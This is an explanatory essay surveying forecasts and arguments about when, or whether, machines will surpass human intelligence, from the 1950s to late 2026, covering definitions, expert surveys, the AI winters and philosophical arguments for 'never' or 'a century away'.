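# Whether machines will surpass human intelligence only in the distant future: the forecasts, the arguments and their record since the 1980s

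## What is being forecast, and where machines stand at the end of 2026

Researchers have tried to predict when machines will become more intelligent than people for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Since the 1980s, some have expected it within decades, others in a century or more, and others never. These forecasts differ partly because "surpassing human intelligence" can refer to at least five different events, and a date for one is a poor guide to the date of another.

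### Five events under one name

The oldest of the five is passing for a person in conversation. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast that by 2000 computers would answer questions well enough to pass for human, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. A machine could do that and still be very bad at keeping a company's accounts.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Writers disagree about how much work counts as "most" and which people to compare AI with. The journalist Musser collects several answers in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI suggested that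 its model Astra was AGI or close to it. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pioneered the idea, thinks current systems still fall short, since a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. Musser points out that people now tend to conflate generality with level of intelligence, which are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, for example, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

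Forecasters use tighter definitions so that their predictions can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is far more demanding than the one Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used, though it excludes physical work.

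Two more events come from the surveys of AI researchers that the group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines both. Human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (the surveys say "high-level"), is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour, or FAOL, is reached when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also concern whether automation is feasible, not whether it is adopted, so a law requiring human drivers would delay neither date.

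Superintelligence, the last of the five, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. It requires a wide margin over the best minds, whereas HLMI requires only that machines beat human workers, perhaps narrowly. The mathematician I. J. Good described much the same thing in 1965 under the name "ultraintelligent machine". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a 1959 passage in which Good had already explained why it might follow quickly once machines became good enough. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable machine can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Good expected an "explosion" at that point, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement. Forecasters who accept the argument expect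 superintelligence soon after human-level AI, while those who doubt it may put it decades later.

An engineer could consistently expect AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense, by 2033 and FAOL only around 2090. She might think that software will soon do nearly everything people do at a desk, but that building a machine to rewire an old house more cheaply than an electrician is a separate problem of hardware and dexterity that will take much longer to solve. People would count her as an optimist or a sceptic depending on which of the two dates they heard.

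In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116. The two look like nearly the same event, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The dates are aggregates of 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so they are not one respondent's pair of dates. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. Thinking through particular jobs first, as the FAOL question required, may have made them more cautious. Or they may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. A report that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047 would be a fair summary of this survey, and so would one that gave 2116.

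### How to read a timeline

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Careful timelines spread probability over a range of dates, and headlines usually report the median, which is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. For a group of forecasters, the median can also mean the middle answer. It is not a prediction that the AI will arrive in that particular year. The forecast behind the 2047 date also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and left half of its probability for the years after 2047, so it would not be refuted if HLMI arrived in 2035 or had still not arrived by 2060.

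To produce the 2047 date, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set, and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so someone who believes that HLMI may never arrive can appear in the result only as someone who expects it extremely late. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume, when answering the HLMI question, that science continues without major negative disruption, so the 2047 date doesn't account for events such as a war that destroys laboratories.

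Other forecasts are explicitly conditional. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, with a quarter of the conditional probability falling by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% of cases in which AGI comes after 2100 or never. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the probability across all cases.

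| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the overall chance reaches 50% around the later 2050s, several years after the published median. This date is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, and no single expert necessarily gave both. The difference grows quickly as the chance of arrival falls. A forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance this century and a conditional median of 2050 would have no overall median before 2100.

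Forecasts can also miss in either direction. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 may have erred in the other direction. They gave machines a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model produced a proof of one. Whether this counts as a machine solving the problem depends on how much of the work one credits to the model, and the forecast always left some chance of a solution by 2026. A single early or late result seldom shows that a probabilistic forecast was wrong, but a long run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

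### Before 1980

The first generation of AI researchers was optimistic, though less uniformly than its reputation suggests. Simon's best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and Timelines Wiki to 1965. But Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was forecasting anything like HLMI. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote more plainly in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A 1970 *Life* magazine article attributed an even bolder forecast to him, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains enough errors (it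 calls Alan Turing "Ronald") that it is poor evidence. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take a decade.

Governments began cutting funding before these dates arrived. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. The British government used a 1973 report by James Lighthill to justify ending support for AI research in all but two universities, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI spending at about the same time. Many histories call this the first "AI winter". Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist who later wrote a history of the field, disagrees; he counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because promising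 applications kept total funding up. But the histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the general problem was. In a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, 42% of respondents already expected adult human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

### The boom and collapse of the 1980s

Funding returned for a narrower kind of AI, the expert system. This is a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions in one small field, typically by applying many if-then rules that engineers have drawn from interviews with the specialist. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project,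 a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. According to figures Muehlhauser cites, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Older researchers had seen this before. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott warned there that inflated expectations would end in disaster, and within a few years they did. Expert systems proved costly to maintain and brittle outside their narrow fields, and in 1987 the market collapsed for the specialised computers that many of them ran on. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, having produced working parallel computers but not the conversing, reasoning machines its planners had advertised. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher,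 told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was liable to be thought "a nutcase".

This climate shaped the modern long-range forecasts. The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to an estimate of the brain's, rather than relying on what the programs of the day could do. Researchers who preferred to say "a century or more" could point to two rounds of broken promises. The second round is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow products, and we can learn little from their failure about forecasts of general intelligence, which hardly anyone was then making.

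### Late 2026

The most striking recent result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and he writes in his note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and is too long for any human to read in full. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on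 machines to check new results* calls the machine check as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. Alpöge says he has yet to master much of the surrounding mathematics.

Mathematics and programming suit current training methods because a computer can mark the answers. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. On the same day as Alpöge's proof, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks than METR's earlier tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at judgement than at coding, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

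AI also speeds up AI development, though the amount is hard to measure. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the gain to AI use. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mostly as assistants, and that the company removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so outsiders have to take much on trust. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam examines internal figures from two other companies and finds that models reach 80% success only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI.

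A new model does not always improve on the last in every respect. The newsletter writer thezvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in early December, had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. All of these results concern work done on a computer. They bear directly on AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, but much less on FAOL, which also requires machines to be able to do physical jobs such as an electrician's.

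## The view that machines can never match human intelligence

Some philosophers and scientists think that no machine will ever match human intelligence. Only a minority of experts answer "never" in surveys, but the arguments for this view need separate treatment because they don't depend on trends in computing or on how hard the remaining engineering looks.

An argument that machines can never match human intelligence may show that no machine of any design could perform as well as a person. It may show only that one way of building machines will fail, which delays human-level AI until somebody finds another way. Or it may concern something other than performance, such as whether a machine understands what it is doing. HLMI, FAOL and AGI are all defined by what machines can do, so an argument about understanding has no bearing on when any of them will arrive.

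### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument about machine understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the book prescribes, and passes them back. The book is so good that the people outside take the answers for a native speaker's, yet the man does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols only by their form. Form alone does not give symbols a meaning, he reasoned, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

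The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, Searle argued, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this exchange.

Forecasters don't need to settle Searle's argument, because he assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's and denies only that producing them amounts to understanding. A program that did every accountant's work better and more cheaply than accountants would count towards HLMI whether or not it understood money. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Searle's paper among its five case studies, but his argument is an odd sort of prediction, because a machine's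 performance could neither refute nor confirm it.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus did argue about performance. He was a philosopher teaching at MIT when he wrote a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy. He expanded the attack in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which appeared in the middle of the expert-system boom. The argument runs roughly as follows:

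- Human skill rests on know-how, a trained and mostly unconscious sense of what matters in a situation, which people acquire through having bodies, needs and a culture.
- Nobody can write this know-how down in full as facts and rules.
- A computer program can only apply rules to facts.
- So no program can match human skill.

A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and may be unable to state any rule. Dreyfus therefore thought that when the makers of expert systems asked specialists for rules, they got beginners' rules that the specialists had stopped using years before. Dreyfus also complained that AI researchers treated hypotheses as axioms, such as that the mind works by formal rules and that people can formalise all knowledge.

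Alan Turing had already answered part of this in 1950, when he pointed out that failing to find the rules that govern behaviour does not show that there are none, because nobody can ever be sure of having searched enough. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat the point against Dreyfus in their standard AI textbook. The point is logically fair, but it would not have helped a company whose expert system had broken down.

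A more damaging reply came from machine learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the examples. The computer still follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody has to write rules for driving or recognising faces, and engineers usually can't read such rules off the weights afterwards. So the know-how can be in the machine even if Dreyfus was right that no one can spell it out.

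By 1992 Dreyfus agreed that neural networks could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes he considered essential to expertise, but he did not give up his larger claim. In a 2007 paper he argued that a successful program would have to model the particular way people are embedded in the world, including their needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background.

Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based AI but wrong about chess. He explained in advance why programs built from explicit rules would be brittle outside narrow fields. In chess, he argued that strong players notice at once which part of the board matters instead of counting through thousands of moves, and he expected programs that merely counted to remain weak. In 1967 he lost a game to one of them, Mac Hack. He protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess, only that none yet played it well. But in 1997 IBM's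 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by counting through some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus replied that chess is an isolated domain, unlike the rest of human life. That may be true, but his account of how people play was a poor guide to what a machine needs to win.

Learned systems have since begun to work in less isolated domains too. Dreyfus gave examples such as recognising a face, driving to work or finding the right thing to say. Phones now unlock by recognising their owners, companies run driverless taxis in several cities, and language models can converse on almost any subject. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game whose experts often explain a move by saying that it felt right. These successes do not show that learning can capture every kind of know-how, and machines are still a long way from mastering the skilled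 manual trades. But the claim that no program can have know-how because nobody can formalise it has failed, and the argument now holds only against attempts to write intelligence out by hand.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), tried to use mathematical logic to show that machines are limited in principle. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic (a consistent system never proves a contradiction), Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". He showed that if F proved G, it would also prove a contradiction. A consistent F therefore does not prove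 G, and since this is what G asserts, G is true.

Lucas and Penrose reason from there:

- A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system F.
- The computer can't prove its own sentence G.
- A human mathematician can see that G is true.
- So the mathematician's mind is not equivalent to any computer.

Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To get ahead of the machine, she must also know that F is consistent, and there is no general method for finding that out. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Good logicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he considered secure, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. A formal system matching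 all of a mathematician's reasoning, if one exists, would be far more complicated than Frege's. She could hardly certify that it is free of contradictions, and her own reasoning might contain some.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that people can recognise the truth of certain sentences that a given machine can't prove, an ability no ordinary job depends on. To draw a conclusion about intelligence in general, Penrose must also claim that human understanding as a whole relies on some physical process no computer can simulate. He looks for this process in a future theory joining quantum mechanics and gravity. Such a process would limit digital computers, though perhaps not a machine built to exploit the same physics. Nobody has yet shown that the brain uses such a process.

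Penrose thought the human advantage was easiest to see in mathematics, which is now among the things AI does best. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is in Lean, a formal system of the sort Gödel studied. The proof doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, because Gödel's theorem shows that such a system cannot prove some sentences, but doesn't rule out proofs of others. It does suggest that the sentences machines can't prove, if people can prove them at all, are far from the problems mathematicians work on.

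### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have made the most sustained recent case for "never", in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because it would have to emulate human dialogue. They held that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and therefore no program that implements one. Language models have since made it harder to argue that machines must fail at dialogue. The book extends the reasoning to the whole human organism. As Landgrebe and Smith (2023) summarise it in *Why machines do not understand*, a computer can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. They add that machines will never have a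 will or consciousness, which is a separate matter from performance.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates and defends the authors' argument that machines can never match human intelligence. Its premises are that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, that mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. A complex system in their sense evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states.

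The argument's formal core is a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after a hundred rounds the average is about $13,000 but the typical player has about 50 cents, so the average is a very poor prediction for almost every individual.

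Machine learning fits a model to past data, and the theory guarantees good performance on new data only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their environments are non-ergodic, so the future always differs from the sample, and a good score in training does not guarantee good performance afterwards.

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith cites the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. They answer, correctly, that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate. Another reply is that the brain is a physical system, and a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any physical system. This rests on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985,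 which they consider a poorly supported conjecture. They also object on practical grounds that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around them, and that nobody could measure all this.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They claim that nobody will ever obtain the right model. That would rule out human-level performance only if there were no way to achieve it without modelling a mind. Landgrebe and Smith think there is none, because they believe intelligence requires the whole system to work. They point out that drugs and psychiatric illness impair thought by disturbing only part of the brain. But this doesn't show that only a complete copy of a brain can work well. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess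 without modelling his mind.

The argument also moves too quickly from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A learned system may do well or badly when new data differ from old, and one has to test it to find out. People are in the same situation, because they learned everything they know from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But then at least one physical system copes with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and they need a further reason why no artificial system could. Non-ergodicity can't be the whole reason, since Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and takes only two lines to model. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the premise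 that such systems lack the recurring patterns a model could use, which is close to what they set out to prove.

Much of Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper criticizes the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Leaked solutions inflate scores, while tests that reject correct programs lower them. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably conclude that bad benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible.

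Landgrebe and Smith do make one testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on new material properly withheld from training, because machines cannot cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data. Six weeks after the date on their paper, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. No one had proved it before, so the model can't have memorised the answer. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a person guided the work and that mathematics, with its fixed rules, is not the open-ended environment they have in mind. But their argument would then rule out less than the paper's title suggests.

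### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume that human cognition is a form of computation, which means that a program could reproduce it in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program in practice by learning from data.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, without error or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a program that does what she wants is certain to exist. The standard for success is also very low. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, a program choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and hers only has to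 do slightly better. Her method doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes the square of the size needs 10,000 steps, while one that doubles its work with each unit of size needs more than 10³⁰. The proof that Ingenia's problem is intractable works by contradiction:

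1. It starts from an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of strings labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no efficient solution.
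2. Now suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could give it the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. She would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beat chance, she would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. With high probability she would be right.
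5. She would then have an efficient solution to the puzzle, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So she can't have an efficient learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that real AI systems, which engineers train in limited time, must be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They call such systems "decoys" and consider it astronomically unlikely that one built within the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest argue that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, easily expose these systems as decoys.

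The dispute is over what intractability means here, since the term describes the worst case. A problem is intractable if no method solves *all* of its instances efficiently, even if many of them are easy. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a tiny neural network with two hidden units and one output. They showed that deciding whether any weights make the network fit a given set of examples perfectly is one of the famously hard problems. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights. They accept a good fit, whereas the theorem concerns a perfect one, and their data are not constructed to make training hard. The theorem does show that the existence of good weights is no reason to expect that anyone can find them.

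Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the Ingenia proof does not account for the difference between learning from human behaviour and learning from any source of data. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples that come from human behaviour, but in the proof the learning method has to cope with examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with human behaviour. So the proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every source of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not show whether an efficient method could learn from human behaviour in particular.

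Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The same proof then implies that no one can learn to classify the photographs, though a neural network did so with great success in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof, or the way it formalises the problem, must therefore be flawed.

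One defence of the theorem is that it does restrict the data, since it covers only sources from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Guerzhoy answers that these still include sources unlike anything people do, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to be impossible to predict. Another possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must contain the hard cases too. But people have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the data include those written steps, and without them the task may become unnatural, like predicting an encrypted message without the key.

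Guerzhoy also points out that every real learning system has built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. A structure suited to learning human behaviour may exist, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it does. To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would then have to show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

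Even a repaired proof would cover only machines that learn to behave as people do. HLMI instead requires machines to do people's tasks better and more cheaply. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and soon beat every earlier version of the program. Because it did not play like a person, it might have failed by Dr. Ingenia's standard.

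## The view that it is possible but a century or more away

People who hold this view accept that a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. They think researchers lack most of what they would need to build one, and that impressive products are weak evidence of how much is missing. Many add that forecasts of quick success have a long record of failure. Some expect it to take a century or several. Others say only that nobody knows enough to give a date, which is a different claim, though people often quote it in support of a long wait.

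### Missing ideas

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence. In slides for a talk on the subject, McCarthy (2004) wrote that humans can make computers do anything humans can do, and estimated the time needed as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He did not think that computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural networks would be enough. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers believe the field needs new fundamental ideas, and that this is why no one can predict when it will succeed. He had held this view since at least 1974.

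Nobody can schedule a discovery the way an engineer schedules a bridge, because the steps aren't known in advance, but that doesn't mean the discovery is far off. Suppose AI needs three more ideas, which arrive at random, one every twenty years on average. There is then a 10% chance that all three arrive within 22 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 106 years. McCarthy points out that nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how often they arrive, so the range should be wider still. His argument supports uncertainty in both directions, and his answer includes both five years and five hundred.

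In 2007 McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. He took a machine's need for far more computation than a person to do equally well as a sign that its programmers did not understand the task. His example was the board game Go. Programs played it very badly, he thought, because nobody had worked out how to divide a position into parts, analyse them separately and then analyse how they interact.

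DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat the best human players without anyone writing that procedure down. It combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. Either the networks learned something like McCarthy's missing mechanism, or the program didn't need it. McCarthy had allowed for this in his 2004 slides, where he wrote that a learning system might reach human-level performance without giving anybody an understanding of how. If machines can reach that level before anyone understands how, a lack of understanding is a poor guide to how long it will take. Researchers may still need new ideas. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a new idea when Google researchers published it in 2017, though people disagree about whether it was fundamental or a refinement of something old.

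### How much of the distance is behind us

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent about nine years as an AI researcher, tried to estimate how long human-level AI would take. In August 2012, after a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, he guessed that in twenty years the field had come 5–10% of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. He then asked other experienced researchers he met the same question about their own subfields. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogical reasoning, said 5%, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. Hanson reported that 5–10% was the typical answer and that hardly any of the researchers had noticed progress speeding up.

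If twenty years covers 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 years, or 400 if it covers only 5%. Subtracting the twenty years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years.

Hanson's method has merit because he asked researchers about the past of the small area they knew best. Most surveys ask them to predict the future of an entire field, which nobody has much practice doing.

But he asked fewer than twenty people, and they were the ones he happened to run into. Their answers also have no unit, so it is hard to say what 5% of the way to human-level analogical reasoning would look like, or how to tell it from 10%. Two researchers who had watched the same progress could easily give those two answers, and their forecasts would then differ by two centuries.

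The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. The table shows how the remaining wait changes if each later twenty-year period brings more or less progress than the one before it.

| Ground covered in each later twenty-year period | Years left if 10% is done | Years left if 5% is done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as in the last | 180 | 380 |
| Twice as much as in the last | about 48 | about 66 |
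| Half as much as in the last | never arrives | never arrives |

Hanson's respondents had seen no acceleration, so he had some reason to choose the top row. But only weeks after his post, a neural network succeeded on ImageNet, and companies began to spend far more on training. Over the next ten years, the computation used for the largest models rose about five-million-fold. At his conference, Hanson had been most impressed by a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges found about 27% of the descriptions true. Current models describe videos in fluent paragraphs and are usually right.

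Extrapolating each subfield separately also assumes that each advances independently, but a single method, training large neural networks on a great deal of data, advanced vision, translation and conversation together. Hanson's defenders can answer that full automation depends on every subfield, so the slowest one determines when it arrives, and researchers in robotic manipulation were among the most pessimistic people he asked.

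In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson predicted that engineers would first build machines that match people by scanning human brains and running them as software, perhaps within about a century. His estimate of two to four centuries applied only to AI that people program in the usual way.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates the exponential growth of computing power and expects machine intelligence to transform civilisation around 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving, but they thought nobody could write software with human-level intelligence without first understanding scientifically how human cognition works.

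Allen and Greaves argued that scientific understanding does not grow exponentially. The closer scientists look at a natural system, the more special cases they find, and the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need to make further progress. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to be strongest in the study of the brain, because evolution has shaped the brain's circuits individually for particular purposes. They allowed that an unforeseen breakthrough could bring the singularity sooner, but expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether it was near.

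Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month that software improves too. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute by 2003. Of this 43-million-fold improvement, faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than Allen supposed. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, or perhaps 50 million after removing repetition, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections. He concluded that most of the brain must come from a modest set of patterns, repeated many times and then adjusted by learning.

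Neither example is much help in predicting when machines will surpass human intelligence. Production planning was a well-defined problem, and the mathematicians working on it knew exactly what a correct answer was. The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for a brain can be, but we can infer little from it about how hard it is to find instructions that work, since even a short combination to a safe can be hard to guess.

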